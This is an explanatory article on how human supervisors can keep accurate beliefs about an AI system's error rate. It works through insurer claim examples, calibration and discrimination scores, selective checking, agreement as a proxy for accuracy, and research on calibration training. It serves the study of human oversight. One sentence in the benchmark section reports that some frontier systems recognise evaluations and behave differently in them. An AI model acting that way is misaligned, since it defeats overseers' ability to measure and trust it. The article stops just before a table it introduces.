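# Keeping human supervisors' beliefs about an AI's error rate accurate over long deployments

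## What it means to know how often an AI is wrong

Organisations that hand routine decisions to an AI system usually keep a person responsible for the results. This supervisor decides how much of the AI's work to check and when to stop the system. Both decisions depend on a belief about how often the AI is wrong. That belief is hard to keep accurate because, over months of ordinary use, the supervisor sees thousands of outputs but rarely learns whether any particular one was right. Researchers have studied this problem under the names "trust calibration" and "appropriate reliance". The tools for scoring such beliefs come largely from weather forecasting, and weather forecasters are the standard example of people who know how reliable their own judgements are.

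Suppose an insurer uses an AI to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. In those 200 cases, it either pays a claim the policy does not cover or refuses one that it does. A reviewer looks at every claim before the decision goes out and notices 30 of the errors, a catch rate of 15%. The other 170 errors reach customers.

### An error rate belongs to a population and a period

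An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a stated population of tasks over a stated period. Suppose 8,000 of the insurer's monthly claims are for broken windscreens and 2,000 are for injuries. The AI gets 40 windscreen claims (0.5%) and 160 injury claims (8%) wrong, so its error rate across all claims is 2%. All three rates are correct for the same AI in the same month, so a statement about "the AI's error rate" is too vague to test unless it specifies the population.

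Counting errors also requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for an output, established by something more reliable than the supervisor's first impression. For an injury claim, a senior adjuster might establish it by working through the file from the beginning without seeing the AI's decision. The reviewer's approval can't serve as ground truth, because the reviewer approved 170 wrong decisions.

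A supplier's validation figure normally comes from a different population of cases than the AI handles in use. Suppose the supplier tested the AI on old claims, 95% of them for windscreens and 5% for injuries. If the AI were exactly as accurate on each type as it is in use, it would get just under 0.9% of the test claims wrong. The supplier could honestly print that figure in the contract, since the test contained no mistake, but it is less than half the error rate in use.

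*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what people can infer from test scores, treats this as an estimation problem. The error rate on a test set estimates the expected error, which is the average over new cases from the same population. The estimate is good only if the test set is large enough and the new cases do come from that population. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, so two models can differ clearly on the test but not detectably beyond it. Even that wider universe contains only questions like the ones in the test, and next spring's claims may not be like them.

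The gap between an AI's test score and its performance on new work can be very wide. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had to turn technical drawings into computer models of parts. It rebuilt both example parts perfectly, then scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on held-out parts of the same kinds. Those two scores are illustrations, not averages. Asking the AI for its own estimate would not have closed the gap, because all fourteen models in the study overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes error-prone models whose benchmark results resembled those of more reliable ones. A newer complication is that some frontier systems can recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).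 A supervisor can reasonably use a test score as a first guess, but only counting errors in the live work can confirm it.

### Belief, trust and reliance

A belief about an error rate is a number that can be right or wrong. Most research on people who work with machines has measured other things, and the older research on automation, which covered autopilots, ships and factory controls, focused on trust. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this older research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or overrides outputs. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance only as far as time and workload permit.

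Building on work from the 1980s and 1990s, Lee and See also argued for trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than for more trust. More trust would have helped in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. It would not have helped the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground.

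How much people rely on an AI often differs from how much they trust it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI's competence, in mathematics for instance, but still relied on it when they were stuck at two in the morning and had nobody else to ask. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Yet according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how many times users follow the AI. This count is weak evidence of what users believe, because a supervisor who approves every claim may think the AI is nearly perfect or may have too many files to check before a deadline.

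Questionnaires have a different weakness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 British adults 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93. People may form a single overall impression, or three similar sliders in a row may invite similar answers. Either way, a trust rating is a poor substitute for an estimated error rate. It is also in the wrong units, so a trust rating of 70 out of 100 neither matches nor contradicts an error rate of 2%. The researchers did not show participants the true diagnoses, and found no evidence that their calibration improved over the 15 cases.

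Fifteen cases is also far fewer than a year of claims. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust in a system to its capability, and found laboratory and online experiments but no field studies.

### What a wrong belief costs

The error rate matters because checking costs money. A simple rule connects the two. Check an output when

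probability of error × cost of an error > cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000 on average, and a check that finds any error costs $10. The AI errs on 2% of claims, so each unchecked claim loses $20 on average and checking is worthwhile. But a supervisor who believes the error rate is 0.3% expects to lose only $3 per unchecked claim, so a $10 check looks wasteful. Over a month of 10,000 claims, this supervisor expects skipping the checks to save $70,000, because checking everything costs $100,000 and the expected errors cost $30,000. The errors actually cost $200,000, so skipping the checks leaves the insurer $100,000 worse off. A supervisor could easily arrive at 0.3% by dividing the reviewer's 30 catches by all 10,000 claims.

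The break-even error rate here is 1%, the $10 cost of a check divided by the $1,000 cost of an error. Factory inspectors have used the same kind of break-even for decades to choose between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. Some mistaken beliefs are harmless, because a supervisor who thinks the rate is 4% when it is 2% will still check every claim. But lowering the estimate from 1.1% to 0.9% reverses the policy for all 10,000 claims, as the supplier's figure of just under 0.9% would have done.

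A check that finds only some of the errors saves proportionally less. If the insurer's routine review catches 15% of errors, it saves an average of 2% × 15% × $1,000, or $3, per claim. The review is worth having only if it costs less than $3 per claim.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller version of the rule, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. The gain from verifying is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the value of correcting it, minus the effort of verifying. When the AI is right 65% of the time but the worker believes it is right 70% of the time, the perceived benefit of detecting errors falls by a seventh, and more workers hand tasks over in conditions where the institution ends up worse off. When the worker believes 60%, more workers do the job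 by hand, and some miss a real gain from using the AI. Because this is a mathematical model with chosen parameters, it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in real workplaces. In the model, even a perfectly informed worker may check too little if the worker has to make the effort of checking while the institution bears most of the harm from errors.

### Calibration and discrimination

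The rule requires the probability that a particular output is wrong. The overall error rate is the right number to use only when nothing distinguishes one output from another, and usually something does. A supervisor's judgement therefore has two separate qualities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well the supervisor can tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

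A calibration curve shows how closely a supervisor's stated probabilities of error match how often the AI is wrong. The supervisor gives each claim a probability of being wrong, and someone later checks which claims were wrong. For each group of claims given the same probability, the curve plots that probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved wrong on the vertical axis. A calibrated supervisor's points all lie on the diagonal. If 1,000 claims are given a 5% probability of error and 50 prove wrong, the point falls on the diagonal. If 100 prove wrong, the point is above the diagonal, which means the supervisor underestimated the risk.

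The Brier score summarizes the whole record in one number, the average squared gap between the stated probability of error and the outcome, where an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. A lower score is better. Suppose the AI decides ten claims and gets two wrong, and four of the ten look odd, including both errors. A supervisor who gives every claim a 20% chance of error has a gap of 0.2 on the eight correct decisions and 0.8 on the two errors. The average of the squared gaps is 0.16. The scores for other answers are as follows.

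| Stated chance of error | Calibrated? | Separates the claims? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all ten | Yes | No | 0.16 |
| 50% on the four odd claims, 0% on the rest | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| 90% on the four odd claims, 40% on the rest | No | Yes | 0.26 |
| 0% on all ten | No | No | 0.20 |

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score for the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters could not improve their marks by stating something other than what they believed. The last row shows this at work: rounding an honest 20% down to "never" makes the score worse. His own example was ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every day. (He added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those of the form now usual.)

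When an AI is fairly reliable, the score hardly changes even if a supervisor's belief about its error rate is badly wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, a supervisor who says 2% for every claim scores about 0.0196, and one who says 0.3% scores about 0.0199. The second supervisor's belief is wrong by a factor of nearly seven and costs the insurer $100,000 a month. For rare errors, it is better to compare the stated error rate directly with the rate found.

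A single score can also hide which quality is lacking. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, examined American seasonal forecasts that looked nearly worthless on the standard skill score. The forecasters had worked from the climate of 1961–90, and the forecast years turned out warmer and wetter, so their probabilities were badly off. But their temperature forecasts discriminated well, because warmth was more common where they had given it a higher chance. Forecasters with that record need a corrected baseline, but their ability to tell which seasons are more likely to be warm is worth keeping.

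### Three hard cases

A supervisor may correctly believe that the overall error rate is 2% but wrongly believe that the AI errs on 2.4% of windscreen claims and 0.4% of injury claims, when the true rates are 0.5% and 8%. Both pairs of rates give the correct total of 200 errors. Following the checking rule, the supervisor sends all 8,000 windscreen claims for checking at a cost of $80,000 and lets 160 injury errors through at a cost of $160,000. The total of $240,000 is more than the insurer would lose by checking nothing. A colleague who knew the rate for each type would check only the injury claims and accept the 40 windscreen errors, for $60,000 in all. The supervisor lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that varies across the parts of a system as their capabilities vary. Calibration, like an error rate, holds for a stated population, and this supervisor is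 calibrated for the month's claims as a whole but not for either type of claim.

Another supervisor knows from a recent audit, a careful check of a chosen sample of outputs against ground truth, that the error rate is 2%, but approves every claim unread and so shows no discrimination between right and wrong claims. Whether this is a mistake depends on the cost of checking. If a check costs $10, approving everything unread wastes $100,000 a month. If it costs $30, the break-even error rate rises to 3%, and approving claims unread is the correct decision. Under a common definition of appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis also use, the supervisor is at fault in both cases, because people are supposed to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this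 definition fails to separate a person's belief about how often the AI is right from the decision about how to use the information at hand. They propose measuring the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom separately from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Their approach is fairer to supervisors, who have to decide before anyone knows which claims are wrong.

Finally, suppose an unusually skilled reviewer catches 120 of the 200 errors, four times the usual number. The reviewer assumes that few were missed and reports an error rate of 1.2%. The insurer would still check decisions at that rate, but if an error cost $600 instead of $1,000, the break-even rate would be about 1.7%, and the insurer would stop checks that were saving it money. The reviewer discriminates very well but is poorly calibrated. Dividing the 120 catches by the catch rate of 60% would recover the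 true 200, but the reviewer can't learn the catch rate from reviewing alone, because the 80 missed errors look like correct decisions.

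## What supervisors infer when nobody tells them the right answer

A reviewer who doesn't know their own catch rate still forms an opinion of the AI, usually by an argument like this:

1. I have seen few errors.
2. When the AI makes an error, I notice it.
3. So the AI makes few errors.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is usually true. The insurer's reviewer really has seen only 30 errors in 10,000 claims. But the second premise is false, because the reviewer notices only 15% of the errors. What the reviewer sees is a product of two rates:

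errors seen per output = error rate × catch rate.

Suppose an insurer's AI errs on 2% of claims and the reviewer catches 15% of those errors. The reviewer would then find errors in 0.3% of claims, or 30 in 10,000. Treating 0.3% as the AI's error rate assumes that the reviewer catches every error. The reviewer would also find 30 errors if the AI erred on 0.6% of claims and the reviewer caught half of them, or if the AI erred on 6% and the reviewer caught one in twenty. To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to measure the catch rate, for instance by planting known errors.

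More experience gives the reviewer good statistical grounds for being surer of an estimate that is still far too low. One month's catches put the rate of visible errors between about 0.2% and 0.4%, allowing for chance. After a year, with 360 catches in 120,000 claims, the range narrows to between 0.27% and 0.33%.

The second premise is hard for the reviewer to doubt. The reviewer remembers only errors that somebody caught, so they can't recall any that went unnoticed.

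Some missed errors come back as complaints. Suppose that 70 of the 170 missed errors are wrongful refusals, the other 100 are wrongful payments, and one in five of the wrongly refused customers appeals. Those appeals reveal 14 more errors, which brings the total found to 44 and raises the estimate to 0.44%. Customers rarely report receiving money they weren't owed. In other kinds of work, the decision itself prevents the supervisor from finding out whether it was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and never learns how the applicant would have done.

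People can also look for errors, find none and be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it contained a silent defect, a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 and missed it in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

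In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but often it could not have exposed the fault. One program, for example, failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to check its work would not. In 35 tasks, the participant did produce evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't understand what it meant.

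The 39% success rate is not a guide to catch rates elsewhere. The researchers put defects into four of the six tasks, and success on the silent ones ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants' confidence was almost no evidence that they were right. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. The researchers then showed participants their first-round results. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Their average confidence on tasks with these defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

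### Checking only what looks wrong

Few supervisors verify outputs at random. Most practise selective checking, verifying only the outputs that already look suspicious. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One seldom reviewed an agent's work unless the agent had stopped working. Another checked the work at first, decided the system was doing a good job and then stopped checking. A third became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

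This is a sensible way to find errors, since odd-looking outputs are more likely to be wrong, but a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose the insurer's reviewer skims all 10,000 claims, carefully verifies the 500 that look odd, and finds the usual 30 errors. The error rate is 6% among the verified claims and 1.8% among the other 9,500, which contain 170 errors. A supervisor who applied the 6% to everything would expect 600 errors a month, three times the real number. One who counted the unverified claims as correct would be back at 0.3%. The second mistake is easier to make because the unverified claims all looked fine. Even careful work on the 500 can't reveal the error rate among the rest, because the reviewer picked the 500 for looking odd.

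Selective checking can also lead to even less checking. Suppose the low count reassures the supervisor, who tells the reviewer to verify only the 250 oddest claims from now on. The reviewer finds 20 errors. The apparent error rate has dropped from 0.3% to 0.2% even though the AI has not changed, and the supervisor may see this as a reason to cut the checking again.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny rises and falls with visible failures. Participants in the coding study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a fairly reliable system, because attention can lapse during the long runs of correct outputs. An AI that errs on 2% of its outputs gets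 49 right, on average, between one error and the next.

### Agreement as a substitute for truth

A supervisor who isn't told the right answer can still compare the AI's answer with their own. If the two match, the AI seems to have got it right. How reliable this check is depends on how good the supervisor's own judgment is.

Suppose there are two possible answers, such as pay or refuse. The person is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, so that the person's being wrong on a claim makes the AI no more and no less likely to be wrong on it. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ab*. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two answers there is only one wrong answer to give. So

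probability of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) show in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people who judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agrees with them will underrate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. If each question has two possible answers and errors are independent, a person who is right 80% of the time agrees with a 95% accurate AI on only 77% of cases, and with a perfect AI on only 80%.

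A supervisor who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by working backwards from agreement to *b*. But agreement changes less than the AI's accuracy does. For a person who is right 80% of the time, each percentage point of AI accuracy moves agreement by only 0.6 of a point. If the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, its error rate doubles, but agreement falls only from 77% to 74%. A supervisor who compared 1,000 cases from before the change with 1,000 from after could easily attribute that drop to chance. Fatigue could also produce the same drop, by lowering the supervisor's own accuracy from 80% to just under 77% while the AI's stays at 95%. And a person who is right only half the time will agree with any AI half the time, whatever the AI's accuracy.

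All of this assumes independent mistakes. In practice, a misleading document may fool both the reviewer and the AI, or a developer may have trained the AI on the reviewers' own past decisions. Shared mistakes raise agreement without making the AI any more accurate. In general,

probability of agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*s*,

where *s* is the share of cases on which both are wrong. With the two accuracies held fixed, each extra percentage point of shared error adds two points of agreement. The effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two systems, as in these examples for a person who is right 80% of the time.

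| AI's accuracy | Where the AI's mistakes fall | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Independently of the person's | 1% | 77% |
| 90% | Independently of the person's | 2% | 74% |
| 90% | Only where the person is also wrong | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | Exactly where the person is wrong | 20% | 100% |

The least accurate AI in the table agrees with the person in every case, while the most accurate one disagrees in nearly a quarter of cases and would be right in most of those.

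Routine review violates the assumption more directly, because the reviewer sees the AI's decision before forming a view. The insurer's reviewer approves 85% of the wrong decisions. If the reviewer also never overrules a correct one, the two of them agree on 9,970 claims out of 10,000, or 99.7%. Inferring a low error rate from that agreement is the same argument as inferring it from seeing few errors. The reviewer would have to decide each claim before seeing the AI's answer for their agreement to provide even limited information.

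### How people judge an adviser without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three laboratory experiments to test whether people actually use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which box held more and stated how confident they were. They then heard the recorded opinion of a virtual adviser and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest received no feedback on individual answers.

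In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from advisers who were right either 60% or 80% of the time and whose mistakes were independent of the participants'. Participants changed their answers more for the more accurate advisers, whether or not they received feedback. By the formula, they would have agreed with the more accurate advisers about 63% of the time and with the less accurate ones about 54%, and they had roughly 100 trials with each to notice the difference.

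The next experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement by including accurate advisers who often disagreed with the participant and inaccurate advisers who usually agreed. People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. One adviser agreed with 79% of participants' correct answers and 83% of their wrong answers, so this adviser's agreement was, if anything, a slight sign that the participant was wrong. Accuracy did have some effect on how people revised their answers, but agreement had a larger effect.

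Pescetelli and Yeung explain that remaining sensitivity by people's confidence in their own answers. An adviser who disagrees with an answer I am sure of is probably wrong, but the disagreement means little if I was guessing. Weighting agreement by confidence works better than counting it, and even allows people to recognise an adviser who is more accurate than they are, but it can also mislead them. In the third experiment, which included 48 people in the analysis, all the advisers had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, but one tended to agree when the participant felt confident. That adviser earned the highest average trust without feedback and the lowest with it, though its lead over one of the other two advisers in the no-feedback condition was within the range of chance.

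The advisers in those experiments spoke with human voices, but Lu and Yin found a similar habit in people working with machine learning models, though these were simple prediction tools rather than today's conversational systems. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people felt sure of their answer. Lu and Yin built three models that gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but kept every model's accuracy at exactly 70%. On ten further cases, where all three models made identical predictions, people relied most on the model that had agreed with them most. They also believed it was more accurate, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

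In a second experiment, the researchers told 466 other workers the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. From then on, the stated accuracy affected how much people relied on the model, and past agreement had no significant effect. This is encouraging, because one number was enough to override a misleading impression built up over 20 cases. But the number was itself noisy because it was based on only 20 cases, and 16 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

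Lu and Yin's last experiment, with 402 workers, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with it on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but not if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure of. Lu and Yin worry that supervisors who feel they lack expertise will likewise ignore such disagreements, which are among the few warnings they get.

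Agreement doesn't always increase reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The researchers arranged for an algorithm to match each person's answer on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. This had little effect on how far people followed the algorithm later. One likely reason is that the researchers had told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave people another basis for judging it. Another is that participants got only 45% of the hard cases right, so the algorithm's agreement with them was almost no evidence that it was right, and they may have sensed this. But among people who received no feedback on outcomes, an algorithm that agreed with them more often made them more confident in their own predictions.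 An AI that shares a supervisor's views may therefore make the supervisor more confident in both the AI and themselves without good reason.

### When the assistant is always wrong

If agreement carries no information and nobody supplies the right answers, people may have almost nothing to learn from. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that created this situation. In the first three, students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Whatever its accuracy, it agreed with the student in two of the four, so students could not have judged its accuracy by counting agreements. In the fifth, it always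 argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the student gave way.

The first experiment told 123 students the right answer after each conversation, and the second told 128 other students nothing. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The third experiment set a harder test for the assistant. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to argue for something false. The researchers also assigned its 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. (Some of them saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the table leaves them out.)

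| Share of students persuaded in the fifth conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of the answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The assistant's record made no detectable difference to reliance when students received no feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% is opposite to the expected direction, but it is small enough to be chance.

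In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and gave them all feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they learn of errors. If supervisors behave the same way, those who get no feedback will keep the favourable view they started with.

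Persuasion measures reliance, and people's beliefs about an assistant's error rate may be more accurate than their reliance on it suggests. After the conversations, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. Students without feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often, but could not tell the other two apart.

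In the first four conversations of the no-feedback experiment, the accurate assistant persuaded students who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while the inaccurate one persuaded them 53% of the time. Yet by the fifth conversation, students were equally easy to persuade whichever assistant they had used. It seems that they could reject a bad argument without thinking any less of the assistant that made it. This is a further problem for the argument from seeing few errors, because even when supervisors notice an error, it may not change their opinion of the AI until somebody confirms it.

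These were five short conversations in a single sitting, with no reward for accuracy and an assistant instructed to argue for a set answer. Months of real work may teach people more. Older evidence also suggests that people can spot a poor adviser without help. Jones and colleagues discuss a study from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received numerical advice. Someone who doesn't know exactly when the US Constitution was signed still knows that 1450 is absurd, and can tell that an adviser who offers a range of nine centuries is guessing. The dots experiment with independent advisers also supports this.

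This reply works best when the adviser is much worse than the person judging it, or when its answers can be visibly far off. A yes-or-no answer has no degrees of error, and an AI can surround it with a fluent explanation. The insurer's supervisor is also in nearly the opposite position to Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants. An AI that gets 98% of claims right may well be better than the reviewer at most of them, and the errors that survive review are the ones that looked plausible. Unaided judgement might protect the insurer from a terrible AI, but a supervisor relying on it is very unlikely to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, given that students could not distinguish an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

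### What approvals and interruptions leave open

Users of AI agents now have far more experience to draw on than the participants in any of these experiments. Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In a February 2026 study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic looked at how people's supervision of the agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it carry out all its actions without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions or more, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

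These figures would appear whether supervisors had learned how far they can trust the agent or held badly wrong beliefs about it. Supervisors may approve more in advance because they have found the agent reliable, and step in more often because they have found out where it fails.

Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action, and Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. The checking rule from the insurance example also applies. A user who thinks one action in 20 is wrong may still approve everything in advance if mistakes are easy to undo, while a user who thinks one in 1,000 is wrong may insist on seeing each step if a mistake could delete a customer database. An observer who saw only their settings would probably guess that the first user expected fewer errors.

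The rise in interruptions has several possible causes. Users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to stop a bad one they would once have refused, so part of the increase may be the same objections in a different form. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Most importantly, an interruption is at best a problem that the user noticed. If users interrupt 9% of turns, we still know little about errors in the other 91%, just as we know little about the claims that remain after the reviewer's 30 catches. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave an unusually high share of satisfied users in the experienced group, whether or not their satisfaction is justified.

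Approvals and interruptions can't show whether these users are calibrated, because they reveal neither the error rate users believe in nor the rate an audit would find. Long experience isn't a safe substitute for those measurements. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had used AI agents more were no better at fixing silent defects than people who had used them less. More skilled Python programmers did fix more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

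## What calibration training can and cannot teach

If long experience doesn't make supervisors' beliefs accurate, an employer might try calibration training, in which people answer questions, state how likely each answer is to be right, and then see how well their probabilities matched the results. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, and companies now sell it. It often changes the probabilities people state, but supervisors of an AI mostly misjudge its error rate for a different reason.

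### Three kinds of feedback

Stone and Opel (2000) distinguish three kinds of feedback in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. Outcome feedback tells people whether a particular judgement was right. Performance feedback compares a set of their judgements with the results, for instance by showing that their "90% sure" answers were right 75% of the time. Environmental feedback teaches people about the task itself. A doctor might learn, for example, that a high fever is a sign of pneumonia.

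Suppose the insurer's reviewer writes down how likely the AI is to be wrong on each of 200 claims, and a senior adjuster then reworks all of them. Telling the reviewer that the AI wrongly refused claim 57 is outcome feedback. Telling them that the AI erred on only one of the 40 claims they marked "10% likely to be wrong" is performance feedback. Telling them that the AI often misreads policies with two named drivers is environmental feedback.

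Outcome feedback is the simplest kind to give, but its results are mixed. Baranski and Petrusic found that telling people after every trial whether they were right improved their discrimination on difficult perceptual tasks. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites their work as evidence that outcome feedback does not improve calibration. Stone and Opel describe one experiment in which seeing the answers to five deceptively hard practice questions made people less confident, and another in which outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. They suggest that outcome feedback helps when it happens to give people an accurate idea of their overall performance. A few outcomes from a fairly reliable AI may not do that. If the AI errs on 2% of its claims, a supervisor who learns the truth about 50 random claims has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

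### What trainees learn

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980) is the classic test of performance feedback. Trainees completed 11 sessions, each with 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions, and gave the probability that each of their answers was right. After each session, they received their calibration curve and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with only three sessions. In the first experiment, the skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Transfer was also limited in the second. About a third of the trainees already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

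The speed of the improvement suggests that people were learning to put more accurate numbers on their doubt. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) divides a confidence judgement into two steps. A person first feels doubt and then turns that feeling into a number. Someone whose "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can correct the second step by writing 75% instead. People can learn to do this in one session, without any new knowledge of the questions. This correction leaves discrimination unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order from most to least doubtful.

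Koriat and colleagues did not think this was the whole explanation. Trainees who had only learned to adjust their numbers should also have improved on questions about other subjects that used the same probability scale, but they didn't. The researchers suspected that people also neglect evidence against an answer once they have chosen it. In an experiment with 200 people, asking for one reason why the chosen answer might be wrong improved calibration, while asking for a reason in its favour had no effect.

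The gains from training seemed to last. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), 15 of the trainees came back between three months and a year later to answer 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. Twelve untrained people overstated their accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while the trainees understated theirs by 2.9 points and had the best calibration scores. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, overcorrected. They understated their accuracy by 6.8 points, and their calibration scores were no better than the untrained group's. Simply warning supervisors that people trust AI too much could also make them overcorrect.

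Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were cautious about the trainees' success because the new test was about as hard as the training. The trainees had learned a level of confidence that suited one level of difficulty. When the share of right answers rose by 10 percentage points from hard questions to easy ones, they raised their stated probabilities by only about 3 points, which was no better than the untrained group.

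### Calibration and discrimination need different lessons

Stone and Opel tested performance and environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy, to 84 students who knew little about art history, and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, which consisted of their own calibration graphs and a few minutes of individual advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. A second group received environmental feedback, a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

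In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence. A higher discrimination score is better.

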